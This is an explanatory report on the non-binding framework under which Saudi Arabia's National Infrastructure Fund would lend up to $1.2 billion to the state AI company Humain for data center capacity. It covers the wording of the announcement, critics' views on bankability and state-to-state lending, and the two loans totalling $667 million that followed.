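# The $1.2 billion financing framework for Humain's AI data centers in Saudi Arabia

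## The Davos announcement and the two parties

Humain is a Saudi state company that builds data centers for artificial intelligence, rents out computing power and develops AI models. On January 21, 2026, during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, Humain and the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a Saudi state development lender, announced a "Strategic Financing Framework Agreement" of up to $1.2 billion. The money would help Humain develop up to 250 megawatts (MW) of data center capacity in Saudi Arabia. The industry measures data centers by power because the power supply largely determines how many computers a site can run. Humain's plan would increase the country's total data center capacity by roughly half from the first quarter of 2026, when the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology put it at more than 467 MW.

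### The text of the announcement

The two parties described the agreement in a joint press release, which Infra (2026) distributed through Business Wire. The substance of the release is three short paragraphs long.

The release opens by announcing "up to $1.2 billion" in financing for AI and digital infrastructure projects in Saudi Arabia. This wording sets a maximum but no minimum, so a loan of $100 million would also fit it. The stated purpose is broader than data centers, since "digital infrastructure" could include power equipment or network cables.

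The release next refers to "non-binding financing terms" for developing up to 250 MW of "hyperscale" capacity, meaning very large data centers like those the biggest cloud companies run. The 250 MW is also a maximum. The parties mention the $1.2 billion and the 250 MW close together, but they never present the sum in the release as the full price of the capacity.

The data centers "will deploy leading edge GPUs for AI training and inference", for local, regional and global customers. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that most AI developers use. Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model to answer its users. The word "will" is firmer than any of the wording before it, but the whole plan still depends on non-binding terms.

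Finally, Infra and Humain "agreed to explore" an AI data center investment platform, which is a weaker commitment than agreeing to create one. The two would anchor the platform, and Saudi and foreign institutional investors, such as pension funds and insurers, could invest alongside them. Infra's chief executive, Esmail Alsallom, told Asharq Al-Awsat that he wanted a repeatable model that would pool data centers, standardize them and attract long-term capital (*Saudi Infrastructure Fund Announces $1.2 Bln 'HUMAIN' Financing in Davos*, reprinted by GulfBase, 2026). The idea fits a regional pattern described in Arab News' *Arab Gulf readies infrastructure to attract long-term capital* (2026), in which Gulf governments, development banks, sovereign investors and private capital increasingly share the cost of large projects.

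In their quoted remarks, neither chief executive claimed that Infra had lent anything. Humain's Tareq Amin said the framework "positions HUMAIN to respond with speed and scale" to growing demand for computing. Alsallom called it "an important step" in expanding Infra's role.

### "Secured" and "non-binding"

Some press reports made the financing sound more certain than the announcement did. AFP's *Saudi's Humain secures $1.2 bn to expand AI, digital infrastructure* (2026) omitted "up to" from its headline but included it in the first sentence and called the framework non-binding in the second. The headline of Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN secures $1.2 billion AI infrastructure financing* differed from its text in the same way. Arab News' *PIF-backed Humain secures up to $1.2bn to expand AI infrastructure* (2026) kept "up to" but also used "secures". Zawya, a business news site, reported that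 the parties had "signed a financing agreement", and EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, wrote of the Kingdom mobilizing domestic capital to "bankroll its own digital backbone".

In January, Humain had an outline of the terms on which Infra might lend. It had no commitment from a lender, which a company normally has once it has secured financing.

The arrangement resembles a term sheet, in which a lender and a borrower set out the main points of a possible loan before their lawyers draft the contract. Infra could later refuse to lend, offer less, or change the price, and Humain could borrow elsewhere or build less. Ordinarily, neither could sue the other for doing so. Such documents often include a few binding clauses, for example on confidentiality or on who pays the advisers, but the press release does not indicate whether this one does.

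The framework is still useful. Agreeing on an outline saves time in the later negotiation and gives the lender's staff a reason to start examining the project. It also shows other lenders that a state institution is interested. Both parties are state bodies and announced the plan at Davos, so dropping it would be embarrassing, though they are not obliged to go ahead.

Several steps must follow such an outline before the borrower receives any money. The lender checks the project's costs, contracts and risks, and then its board decides. Under Infra's founding law, whose text the Saudi news site Amlak printed, the board approves financing, and the chief executive signs agreements after that approval or within powers the board has delegated. The two sides then sign a facility, a loan agreement that lets the borrower take money up to a ceiling under set conditions. The borrower must meet those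 conditions, which might include building permits or a construction contract, before it can take any funds, a step called a drawdown. In January 2026 Humain and Infra were at the start of this sequence.

### Humain and the Public Investment Fund

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain on May 12, 2025. He is Saudi Arabia's prime minister and chairs the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the sovereign wealth fund that set up the company. PIF invests the state's money and uses part of it to found companies in industries the government wants to develop. The Saudi Ministry of Finance's *Pre-Budget Statement FY2026* lists Humain alongside a duty-free retailer and the company that will build the Expo 2030 world's fair in Riyadh.

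The ministry put the assets that PIF manages at SAR 3.5 trillion ($933 billion) in July 2025. PIF's audited accounts for 2025, which consolidate the companies it controls, show more than SAR 4.5 trillion ($1.2 trillion), as the newspaper Al Bilad (2026) reported. The larger total is about a thousand times the January framework, but both totals include many assets that PIF, Humain's parent, could not quickly turn into cash for a data center. PIF has since brought in the state oil company Aramco as a partner and now holds 51% of Humain, while Aramco holds 49%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

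In the January release Humain described four lines of business:

- data centers;
- computing infrastructure and cloud platforms, meaning computers that customers rent over the internet;
- AI models, including large language models in Arabic;
- AI applications for companies and public bodies.

The framework concerns the first of these and, through the GPUs, the second. The others have produced the products the public is more likely to encounter. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists the Arabic model Allam, the chatbot Humain Chat, a line of computers called Horizon and a product called Humain One. It also reports partnerships with Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, among others. By September 2026 Humain was preparing to sell shares to the public, but it had not announced the offering's size or a definite timetable.

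Humain was already arranging construction before Davos. In December 2025, as Arab News reported, it hired the Saudi contractor Al Moammar Information Systems to design and build an AI data center. It also agreed on a joint venture with the telecommunications company stc, in which Humain would hold 51%. The venture's planned facility could grow to 1 gigawatt (1,000 MW) and would start with 250 MW, "subject to customer demand". The January framework has the same 250 MW ceiling, but Humain and Infra did not say in the release that the financing was for the stc venture, and the match may be a coincidence.

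### Infra

Infra is a development lender, a state institution that finances projects the government wants but commercial banks will not fund on their own. Alsallom said it steps in where a project is too large, too slow to pay back or too risky for commercial finance alone, and tries to make the project attractive to private investors without crowding out the banks. Data centers qualify, in his account, because they need a lot of long-term capital, often before they meet traditional lenders' conditions.

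The cabinet approved Infra's creation in October 2021, according to Saudi Gazette's *National Infrastructure Fund created; target funding SR200 billion projects in 10 years* (2021). The American fund manager BlackRock advised on the launch, according to Middle East Online's *Saudi Arabia launches national infrastructure fund*. Infra has its own legal personality and budget, but it answers to the National Development Fund, which oversees more than 12 state funds and development banks. The National Development Fund's board appoints Infra's seven directors, and Faisal Alibrahim, the minister of economy and planning, chairs Infra's board.

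Lender and borrower therefore belong to the same state and are connected at the highest level of government. When the government set up the National Development Fund in 2017, it made the deputy prime minister chairman of the board, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *National Investment Fund of $92 Billion to Invigorate Saudi Economy* reported. Mohammed bin Salman was deputy prime minister at the time. A loan from Infra to Humain still has a contract and a repayment schedule, but it is weaker evidence of a project's commercial merit than a loan from a bank with no tie to the owner.

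The SAR 200 billion ($53 billion) figure featured in reports of Infra's launch is the value of the projects that the government wanted it to support over ten years, mostly with other people's money, not Infra's capital. *National Infrastructure Fund*, the National Development Fund's official page on Infra, gives no figure for its capital, and neither does the founding law. The law allows Infra to draw on state support, repayments of earlier loans, investment returns, fees and donations, and separately allows it to borrow. It also forbids Infra to take on liabilities greater than its assets, but outsiders cannot calculate that limit without a figure for the assets.

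According to the Saudi Ministry of Finance, Infra made direct commitments of SAR 8.6 billion ($2.3 billion) from its establishment to the middle of 2025 and paid out SAR 6.3 billion of that. Its commitments came to about 19% of the SAR 46.4 billion total value of the projects it helped to finance. The ceiling of the January framework, SAR 4.5 billion, equals slightly more than half of those commitments. Lending the full amount to one young company would be a serious concentration of risk for an institution of this size.

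It would have some precedent, however. The International Energy Agency's *Public support to NEOM project* records $1.5 billion that the National Development Fund provided on Infra's behalf for a project at NEOM, the giant development on the Red Sea coast. A June 2025 deal for two desalination systems at Jubail and Al Khobar is perhaps more typical. Argaam's *Saudi Water Authority to finance SAR 2.4B Jubail, Al Khobar desalination systems* (2025) put its value at SAR 2.43 billion, of which the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank would provide more than SAR 1.6 billion. In December 2025, Infra also launched a healthcare financing initiative with the Saudi Ministry of Health.

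Infra's founding law already counts telecommunications and information technology as infrastructure, so the Humain framework did not require a broader legal mandate, although EnterpriseAM saw it as an expansion beyond transport and utilities. The framework does involve a different kind of risk, because a data center full of GPUs has no guaranteed customers, whereas a country short of fresh water will certainly use a desalination plant.

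### Paying for a data center

Developers usually pay for a large data center with a mixture of equity and debt. Equity is money from the owners, who take the first losses and keep whatever profit remains after everyone else is paid. Debt is borrowed money, which the project repays with interest before the owners receive anything.

Gearing is the share of the cost that debt covers. Lenders watch it because higher gearing leaves them more exposed if the project loses value. Suppose a data center costs $1 billion to build but is worth only $800 million when finished. With gearing of 70%, lenders put in $700 million and owners $300 million, so the owners lose $200 million and the lenders can still recover everything. With gearing of 90%, the owners lose their entire $100 million and the lenders lose another $100 million.

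Infra's founding law allows it to make both senior and subordinated loans. A project repays its senior loans first, so a subordinated lender shields senior lenders from part of the risk. A state lender can make subordinated loans to persuade commercial banks to join a project they would otherwise decline, but taxpayers then carry more of the risk.

Lenders are usually most reassured by an offtake contract, in which a customer commits to rent or buy the capacity. If a financially strong company has promised to pay for a data center for ten or fifteen years, the lender can compare those payments with the loan repayments before construction begins. Without such a contract, the lender has to rely on future demand or a guarantee from the owner.

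Customers generally contract for IT load, the electrical power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads. If these added 30% to the IT load, a site with 250 MW of IT load would need 325 MW from the grid, and a site with a 250 MW grid connection would have only about 190 MW for its computers.

Very little of this information appears in the January release. Humain and Infra did not disclose the loans' interest rate or length, so an outsider cannot judge whether Infra was offering commercial or subsidized terms. They also omitted the ratio of debt to equity, the debt's seniority, and the amount Humain's owners would contribute. They named no site, construction dates or chip supplier, and did not specify whether the 250 MW meant IT load or total power. Some of these omissions are ordinary, because borrowers rarely publish their interest rates and a preliminary agreement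 may well come before the choice of a site. The most serious omission is the lack of a named customer, since an outline like this one would normally need a customer's contract to become a loan that a bank would also make.

Signed loans did follow. In November 2026, as Arab News reported, Infra and Humain concluded two financing agreements worth up to $667 million.

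## What supporters and doubters say about it

Infra and Humain present the financing as normal work for a development lender, which lends early so that private money follows. Consultants who advise on project loans say banks lend against customers' contracts, not company announcements. A third account links Humain's search for investors to its need for American chips. The three accounts are partly compatible. Most of the doubters were discussing Saudi data centers or state spending in general, so applying their arguments to this deal is an inference.

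### The case for a state lender going first

Alsallom argued in an interview with Asharq Al-Awsat that a data center needs most of its money during construction, before it has earned anything. Banks can accept that when they have financed many similar projects and know how often such loans go wrong, but large AI data centers are new to Saudi Arabia. Alsallom said Infra can fit its financing to the asset, which might mean waiting longer for repayment.

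He expects early lending to do more than cover a shortfall in one project's budget. Infra also wants to work out how to structure loans for such assets and develop the market until institutional investors will join. An early loan produces contracts that others can copy, a record of actual costs and, eventually, a repayment history. A pension fund that would never finance the country's first large AI data center might buy a share of the tenth. The investment platform that Infra and Humain agreed to explore would give such a fund a way to invest.

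Economists call this effect crowding in. The opposite, crowding out, happens when a state lender makes loans that banks would have made themselves. Alsallom's assurance that Infra avoids this is hard to check, because it depends on what the banks would have done without Infra. A cheap state loan to a project that banks were ready to finance displaces bank lending even if the project succeeds.

Asked whether the deal meant a new focus on AI, Alsallom said the fund does not choose sectors as such. He said it looks at how far infrastructure supports economic growth, and that AI depends on energy, water and telecommunications as well as data centers. This approach assumes that someone will pay for the computing, but it does not require Infra to predict which AI companies will prosper.

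In January Amin said that demand for advanced computing was "intensifying", in a statement carried by GulfBase. By September he was saying, "My entire capacity is sold before it's deployed," in an interview with Martin (2026) of the news site Semafor, *The 'Switzerland' of AI*. He credited cheap energy, predictable electricity tariffs and plentiful land. In an earlier conversation with Martin (2026), *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*, he said that Humain's data centers cost computing customers about 30% less than those elsewhere, and that the war between the United States and Iran, which began in February 2026, had not slowed demand. If Amin is right, the main danger is building too little, and Saudi Arabia would lose customers if a state lender waited for the banks.

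EnterpriseAM viewed the January announcement favorably for a different reason. It saw a shift from signing memorandums with foreign companies to using Saudi institutions' own money. This view has some merit, because a memorandum costs nothing to sign, while a domestic lender has a budget and must account for what it spends. But the description fits the November loans better, since the January framework was no more binding than a typical memorandum.

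### One state body lending to another

One objection is that Infra is hardly an independent judge of Humain. Arab News reported that when the two signed the November loans in Riyadh, the audience included PIF's governor, Yasser Al-Rumayyan, the National Development Fund's governor, Abdulaziz Al-Arifi, and Infra's own chairman, Alibrahim. A lender in that position may find it hard to refuse a loan. If Humain cannot repay, the Saudi state loses as both owner and lender.

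The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which reviews the Saudi economy every year, has set out general standards for this kind of support. IMF directors (2025) recommended that Saudi industrial policies be targeted, temporary and transparent, and that they give priority to attracting private investment. In *Saudi Arabia* (2025), IMF staff asked the government to closely monitor its contingent liabilities, which are costs the state bears only if something goes wrong, such as a borrower defaulting on a state-guaranteed loan. The IMF (2026) later called for PIF to allocate its capital more selectively and for the private sector to play a greater part.

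Tim Callen, who once led the IMF's missions to Saudi Arabia, called PIF's recent performance "less than stellar" and urged the fund to assess whether its investments are viable, Semafor reported. In an article for the Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington think tank, he concluded that a more focused approach would probably serve the Saudi economy better in the long run.

These criticisms are of Saudi policy and of PIF, and Humain's loans from Infra are a small part of either. Still, the IMF's four conditions are a reasonable test of the January framework. The support was certainly targeted, but it was not very transparent. Outsiders did not know the length of the loans, so they could not tell how temporary the support would be. The framework's only step to crowd in private investment was the plan to explore a platform.

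Alsallom responds that Infra exists to reduce projects' reliance on direct government funding. He would accept that the state pays first, but ask critics to judge the result by who pays later. Amin has a similar aim for Humain as a whole. He told Martin he wants shareholders to provide 30% of its financing and third parties 70%, but admitted, "We're not there yet". He cited a $3 billion commitment from the American investment firm Blackstone as a sign of progress.

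Amin's 70% target answers the objection less well than it seems to, because Infra is not a shareholder in Humain and its loans could count toward the target even though they also come from the Saudi state. Only money from lenders and investors with no tie to the Saudi government would show that Infra had attracted other funding.

### The case for customers first

The main argument against relying on announcements came in August 2026 from the professional services firm Alvarez & Marsal. Its *Financing Saudi Arabia's Data Center Build-Out* says that "bankability", or whether lenders will accept a project on normal commercial terms, is becoming the chief concern for Saudi data centers, ahead of land, power or demand. Lenders mainly look at income that customers have already contracted to pay, and give much less weight to market forecasts. A press release that names a sum of money and a number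 of megawatts gives them no evidence of such income.

The report says that to satisfy them, a project should have an "anchor" customer that takes 60% to 80% of the capacity available on the first day and has a strong credit rating or a connection to a government. The anchor customer does more than anything else to determine how much a project can borrow, for how long and at what interest rate. If Humain opened all 250 MW at once, it would need contracts for 150 to 200 MW to meet this standard.

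The details of those contracts matter as much as their size. Lenders base a loan on the years that a customer has signed for, so the firm recommends terms of at least seven years and advises developers not to count on renewals. It also recommends several protections:

- a take-or-pay clause, under which the customer pays for a minimum amount of capacity whether or not it uses it;
- a clause that passes the cost of electricity on to the customer;
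- compensation if the customer leaves early;
- step-in rights, which let the lender take over the contract if the developer fails.

Without these clauses, even a customer contract for 200 MW could leave the developer unable to borrow much. The firm also advises installing electrical and cooling equipment in stages, as customers sign up. A developer that followed this advice would treat "up to 250 MW" as a ceiling and build toward it only as fast as it signed customers.

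Alvarez & Marsal cites a Riyadh data center that the developer DataVolt is financing as its Saudi evidence. DataVolt signed a customer for 36 of the site's 44 MW and then expected banks to provide about three-quarters of the money. That sequence supports the argument well, but the customer was Humain, which must now find users for that capacity instead of DataVolt. The banks may simply have been comfortable with a state-owned tenant. The case shows that a contract with Humain can help secure bank loans, but it leaves open who will eventually use the computers.

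The report also bears on whether Saudi banks need Infra's help. If the country's capacity grows to about 1 gigawatt (GW) by 2030, the debt required would equal less than 1% of what Saudi banks already lend to the private sector. The banks would then have ample room to lend, and Infra would run a real risk of crowding them out. If developers complete even half of what they have announced, they would need up to $32 billion of debt. Semafor's *Saudi data center capacity projected to boom, but financing a challenge* (2026) summarized the finding that Saudi banks are unlikely to be willing to arrange that much alone. Other large Saudi projects are also competing for the same loans. Alsallom's argument is much stronger in the second case.

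Alvarez & Marsal has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells advice on raising debt, and the report closes with an advertisement for that service. Kurt Davis Jr., who wrote the report, runs the practice in the Middle East and Africa. A firm that sells this advice could be expected to conclude that success depends on how well developers arrange their loans. The firm also profits if developers build more. Davis is skeptical of announcements but not of data centers themselves, and the report calls demand for them "increasingly well established".

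The report is also a little inconsistent. It ranks bankability above power as a concern, then calls the grid connection the "binding consideration" in construction. These are compatible only if an unconfirmed connection helps make a project unbankable. Davis seems to mean this, since he wants lenders to insist on a confirmed connection before they close a loan.

Amin told Martin that lenders and investors ask first who the customer is, so he tries to keep construction in step with sales. According to Martin, Humain has raised debt against contracts with some of the world's largest technology companies, and Amin said that "all of these offtakes are bankable". In October 2026 Humain added a plan that included 50 MW for an American customer it did not name, as reported in The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Banks can ask to see such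 a contract before they lend, but the public has only Amin's word that the contracts are bankable, and he is trying to raise money.

Amin's reply also makes it harder for Alsallom to justify lending by a state lender. Infra says it lends because data centers often need money before they meet ordinary lenders' conditions. If Humain has sold all its capacity under bankable contracts, it already meets the most important of those conditions, and commercial banks should be willing to lend. Both accounts could still be true. Humain may have signed its best contracts after January, or it may want Infra's money for sites that have no customers yet. Its plans may also be too big for the banks even if it has contracts.

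### Doubts about the wider boom

Some critics think even signed contracts give lenders limited protection. *The gigawatt bubble*, from PwC's consulting arm Strategy&, raises the possibility that the world, including the Gulf, is building far too much capacity for AI. Companies laid too much fiber-optic cable during the dotcom boom, and a bust followed. If AI capacity is overbuilt too, the owners of surplus data centers would hold stranded assets, which lose their value long before they wear out. A contract protects a lender from weak demand only while the customer can pay, and in a general bust many customers might try to renegotiate at once.

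Amin, by contrast, thinks the world is still underestimating demand and lacks the power to meet it. Both views are forecasts, and Humain's current sales cannot show which is right, because sales are also usually strong just before a bust.

The war has also raised doubts about the region. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said the conflict had "shattered the illusion of long-term stability in the Gulf", according to The Next Web. The publication expected future data centers there to cost more and take longer to build. Amin responded that the Kingdom's scale is "a strategic advantage". Tara Davies of the investment firm KKR said "this is a game that lasts decades". KKR has set aside part of a new fund for Gulf technology infrastructure, so Davies, like Amin, has money at stake.

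Robert Mogielnicki of the Arab Gulf States Institute offers a reason why Saudi companies announce so much so early. He told Al-Monitor (2025) that new Saudi technology companies like Humain want to convince audiences that the country's ambitions are "very real, feasible, and exciting", and that the speed of the neighboring United Arab Emirates (UAE) makes this more urgent. He was speaking three months before the framework was announced at Davos in January, but it fits his description. An early announcement may attract the customers and lenders that the project lacks, but it is poor evidence that they have already signed on.

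### The case that it is partly about Washington

Humain depends on American chips, and the US government controls their export. Mohammed Soliman, who directs work on AI and computing infrastructure at the Washington advisory firm McLarty Associates, told Fortune magazine that Humain is seeking outside investors partly in response to those controls (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment*).

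Soliman compares Humain with G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi that has reportedly discussed selling a majority stake to American companies. He said both want to stay within the American AI industry and keep their access to chips by accepting outside capital, perhaps even American control. The UAE recently received a favorable export status that Saudi Arabia lacks. Bringing in investors lets Humain pay for construction while preparing for an arrangement like G42's. Soliman did not explain why foreign shareholders would reassure Washington, but the likely reason is that American owners could see how a company uses its chips and would have to obey American law.

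Saudi Arabia announced Humain the day before President Trump reached Riyadh in May 2025. In *Saudi Arabia's AI ambition, and what it means for the United States*, Soliman (2025) described the timing as deliberate. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, has argued that such deals benefit the United States by tying Gulf states more closely to American technology and channeling Gulf money into the companies that make it. AGSI, the institute that employs Mogielnicki, also found that Gulf governments were intent on getting advanced chips for their own technology firms.

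Some analysts see AI investment as a way to buy American military protection. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations called AI "the mother of all insurance policies" in a Semafor article. Semafor treated the theory as untested, noting that Qatar and Saudi Arabia had both obtained security agreements from Washington in the previous year, but arguably through ordinary diplomacy.

This applies only loosely to Infra, because Soliman was commenting on Humain's plan to sell shares to the public and its search for outside money, including a planned $2.5 billion fund. A loan from a Saudi state lender doesn't add an American owner or give Washington any more insight into what Humain does with its chips. The January framework would serve the purpose Soliman describes if American investors joined its proposed investment platform, which would be open to foreign institutions. Otherwise, the loans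 only provide domestic money for construction.

Another, simpler explanation for the search for investors is that PIF has told the companies it owns to rely on it less. For that reason Davis, interviewed for the same article, called the planned share sale "a funding-discipline decision as much as a monetization one". Amin told Martin that an agreement between the two governments gives Humain all the semiconductors it needs and that he sees no obstacles. If he is right, Humain has little reason to sell shares to get chips, although it might still want to protect the access it already has.

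Who invests should help show whether Davis's or Soliman's explanation fits better. A company that only needs money will take it from whoever offers the best terms, while one trying to reassure Washington will prefer American investors, even on worse terms. The largest new shareholder so far is Aramco, another Saudi state company, which fits Davis's explanation better. But Humain has yet to sell shares to the public, which Amin wants to do in both Saudi Arabia and New York.

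### Five disputed questions

Much of this disagreement comes down to five questions of fact.

1. **How much money has Infra committed?** EnterpriseAM treated the January framework as Saudi capital already on the move. On Alvarez & Marsal's reasoning, only signed loans count, along with the conditions attached to them.
2. **What does 250 MW cost?** If $1.2 billion would pay for nearly everything, Infra is financing the project more or less alone. If it would pay for a small part, Infra could be the early lender that Alsallom describes, provided that others follow.
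3. **Who pays the rest, and who loses if the project fails?** Alsallom expects private investors to join. The objection to one state body lending to another gains force if the remaining money also comes from PIF, Aramco or other state institutions.
4. **Who will use the computers?** Amin says he has sold all of Humain's capacity. Doubters want to know the customers' names, how long they have signed for and whether they must pay for capacity they do not use.
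5. **Will the electricity and the chips arrive?** Amin says he worries about neither. Davis considers the grid connection critical to the construction schedule, Mehta doubts the region's stability, and Soliman thinks Humain still has work to do in Washington to keep its supply of chips.

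## How much of the framework has become signed loans

Infra has signed two loan agreements with Humain for a total of up to SAR 2.5 billion ($667 million). That equals 55.6% of the January framework's SAR 4.5 billion ($1.2 billion) ceiling, but Infra and Humain do not seem to have said that the loans count against it. One of the loans finances chips for only a tenth of the 250 MW, and the amount Humain has received is not public.

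### From agreed terms to repayment

A loan of this kind usually passes through six stages, and it becomes harder for the lender to back out as it moves along.

1. Agreed terms: either side can still walk away.
2. Credit approval: the lender's board may approve less than the outline suggested or attach conditions.
3. Signed facility: the lender must now provide money up to the ceiling if the borrower meets the conditions. The borrower can usually take less, although it often pays a small fee on the part it leaves unused.
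4. Conditions met: besides permits and contracts, the borrower may have to show that its owners have paid in their share.
5. Drawdown: the borrower takes the money, generally in installments as bills come due. The lender can refuse an installment if the borrower has broken the agreement.
6. Repayment: this often starts only after construction ends, when the project has some income.

The January framework was at the first stage, and the November loans are at the third. Under Infra's founding law, the loans must have already passed the second. Neither party has announced that Humain has met the conditions for drawing any money.

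The move from the first stage to the third took about nine and a half months. Infra's contract now requires it to pay out an installment if Humain meets the conditions and asks for one.

A signed loan is still not money spent, and a borrower repays only what it has drawn. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), an article on a technology and investment site, slightly overstates the commitment when it calls a signed facility "capital with a repayment schedule." In the middle of 2025, borrowers had yet to receive about 27% of what Infra had committed. Some delay is normal for construction loans, so a low drawdown in the first months would not mean that Humain's projects were in trouble.

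### The two loans

The first agreement lets Humain borrow up to SAR 1.1 billion ($293.3 million) to buy and install GPUs for about 25 MW of IT load, according to CairoScene's *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals* (2026). The second provides up to SAR 1.4 billion ($373.3 million) for substations, transmission lines and grid connections. Humain and Infra want this equipment to support up to 1 GW of IT load at future data centers.

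The grid loan makes up 56% of the total but serves 40 times as much capacity as the GPU loan, because chips cost far more per megawatt than the equipment that delivers their electricity.

The Saudi news site Akhbaar24 left "up to" out of its Arabic headline, *صندوق البنية التحتية يموّل "هيوماين" بـ2.5 مليار ريال* ("Infrastructure fund finances Humain with 2.5 billion riyals"). Its summary also mentions "power stations", which could be read as plants that generate electricity. According to CairoScene's fuller description, the loan pays for equipment that carries electricity to the data centers, and someone else must generate that electricity.

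Reports also disagree about the date. CairoScene and Nexithon Technologies date the Riyadh signing to Sunday, November 8, while Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Secures $667 Million Infra Financing to Advance Saudi Arabia’s AI Infrastructure* (2026) dates it to Monday, November 9. The two sides probably signed on Sunday, a working day in Saudi Arabia, and announced it the next day. TradeArabia's *Infra, Humain ink $667m financing deals for Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) supports this, since it dates only the announcement to November 9. CairoScene lists the senior officials who attended but does not identify the executives who signed for each side.

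Asharq Al-Awsat used "secures" in its headline. The word is more accurate now than it was in January because Humain has contracts, although the amounts are still maximums.

### Do the loans count against the January ceiling?

The published accounts link the loans to the framework only loosely. CairoScene reported that the loans "build on" the framework, and Arab News reported that they "follow" it. Either could be true without the loans using up any of the framework's SAR 4.5 billion.

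Commentators make a stronger claim. Nexithon Technologies wrote that the loans "convert just over half" of the framework, and credited the 55.6% figure to an analysis by another publication, The Edge. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure holds only if both loans count toward the January ceiling.

That assumption is reasonable, because the lender and borrower are the same, and in January they described the purpose as "AI and digital infrastructure projects", which is broad enough to include chips and substations. But the specific terms in Infra's January release covered up to 250 MW of data center capacity, and the grid loan goes well beyond that. Infra also made both loans under a financing program that is open to other companies, so it may be treating the framework as a starting point rather than counting the loans toward it.

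The answer changes the percentage a good deal. The table gives four ways of counting, with amounts in billions of riyals.

| What counts against the ceiling | Amount signed | Share of SAR 4.5 billion | Left under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both loans in full | 2.50 | 55.6% | 2.00 |
| The GPU loan and a quarter of the grid loan | 1.45 | 32.2% | 3.05 |
| The GPU loan only | 1.10 | 24.4% | 3.40 |
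| Neither loan | 0 | 0% | 4.50 |

The second row includes a quarter of the grid loan because 250 MW is a quarter of 1 GW. The last row would apply if Infra meant the November loans to be additional to the framework. Its lending to Humain could then reach SAR 7 billion. Nothing published suggests this, and it would be a very large sum for a lender that had committed SAR 8.6 billion to all its projects by mid-2025.

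Whichever row is right, Humain cannot draw on the amount left under the ceiling without a new agreement, which Infra's board could turn down. Infra is obliged to provide only the loans it has already signed. If Humain draws only SAR 500 million of the GPU loan, for example, Infra must still provide the other SAR 600 million when Humain meets the conditions.

### How far the loans go toward 250 MW

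The GPU loan would equip about 25 MW of capacity, a tenth of the 250 MW in the January framework. The share would be about 13% if the 250 MW included overheads equal to 30% of the IT load. The grid loan would serve four times the January capacity.

A data center needs chips and electricity at the same time, so a site with grid connections for 1 GW and chips for 25 MW can run only 25 MW of computing. These two loans could put at most that much into operation, unless Humain pays for more chips with other money or its customers bring their own.

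According to their published descriptions, neither loan pays for the data center buildings or for most of their cooling and backup power, although the money for "deployment" of the GPUs might cover some fitting out. Humain must already have buildings under way for those 25 MW, or must finance them separately.

Infra also could not finance chips for the whole 250 MW by repeating the GPU loan. That would take ten loans of the same size, totaling SAR 11 billion, more than twice the January ceiling. Either Infra always expected to finance only part of the capacity, or the parties had not yet worked out what the chips would cost.

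The 1 GW figure also needs some caution. It describes what the grid equipment could support and gives little indication of how many data centers Humain has decided to build. *Saudi Arabia's Data Centre Expansion*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, separates such projects by maturity. Some are operating or under construction, some have reached a final investment decision, at which the owners commit their money, and others have only reserved land or signed a memorandum. The firm notes that these stages have very different implications for the timing of electricity demand and for network investment. Humain may have good reasons to build grid connections early, since they take years, but Infra is lending for some capacity that may be at the least mature stage.

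### Infra's financing program

CairoScene reported that the November loans were the first under Infra's AI Data Center Financing Program. Infra and Humain also hope the loans will attract investment from data center developers, large cloud companies and institutional investors.

The government was already advertising this kind of financing in August 2026, when the communications ministry (MCIT) issued an investor brochure called *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026). The brochure describes a "dedicated financing envelope" for capital spending, with long-term loans and flexible repayment schedules, but does not give the envelope's size. Investors apply with help from the ministry's AI Office, and Infra assesses the application.

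The ministry says the assessment takes four months. The four months start only when the applicant has submitted everything Infra requires "in a satisfactory manner", so Infra has a lot of control over when they begin. The two sides may also need time afterward to negotiate the contract. If Humain went through the same process, it must have completed its application by early July to sign in early November. But it may have had a separate process, because it had been discussing terms with Infra since at least January.

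A borrower may be able to combine an Infra loan with other state support. According to the brochure, incentives negotiated deal by deal can include infrastructure funding, and qualifying projects are exempt from customs duty on imported GPUs. It is unknown whether Humain receives any of this support, but if it does, the state is contributing more than the loans alone.

The brochure does not set out what a project must do to qualify for a loan. Nexithon Technologies gives a list, which it attributes to criteria that Infra has published:

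- The project must have at least 10 MW of IT load.
- At financial close, at least 50% of its capacity must be under contract to customers or "in advanced negotiation".
- It should aim for a power usage effectiveness of 1.4 or better.
- It must meet the Tier III reliability standard or a higher one.
- It must be in a designated AI data center hub, with neutral access to the national fiber network and to international subsea cables.

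The size requirement excludes small server rooms but is easy for a company like Humain to meet. The 25 MW in the GPU loan is two and a half times the minimum.

The customer requirement matters most for the dispute between Infra and its doubters. Financial close comes when the loan documents are complete and the borrower has met the conditions for its first drawdown. Infra would want customers for 12.5 MW of the 25 MW in the GPU loan.

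This test is weakened by its wording, because a customer in advanced negotiation has not promised to pay anything. A project could in principle pass without any signed contract. A development lender might defend this as necessary for lending earlier than banks would. But the strength of the test then depends largely on how Infra decides that a negotiation is advanced, and on whether it would withhold the money if the customer later withdrew.

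It is also unclear how the test would apply to the grid loan. Applied literally to 1 GW, it would require signed or nearly signed customers for 500 MW. Infra may have judged the substations by another standard, because they have no tenants of their own, or it may have counted only the first data centers that will use them.

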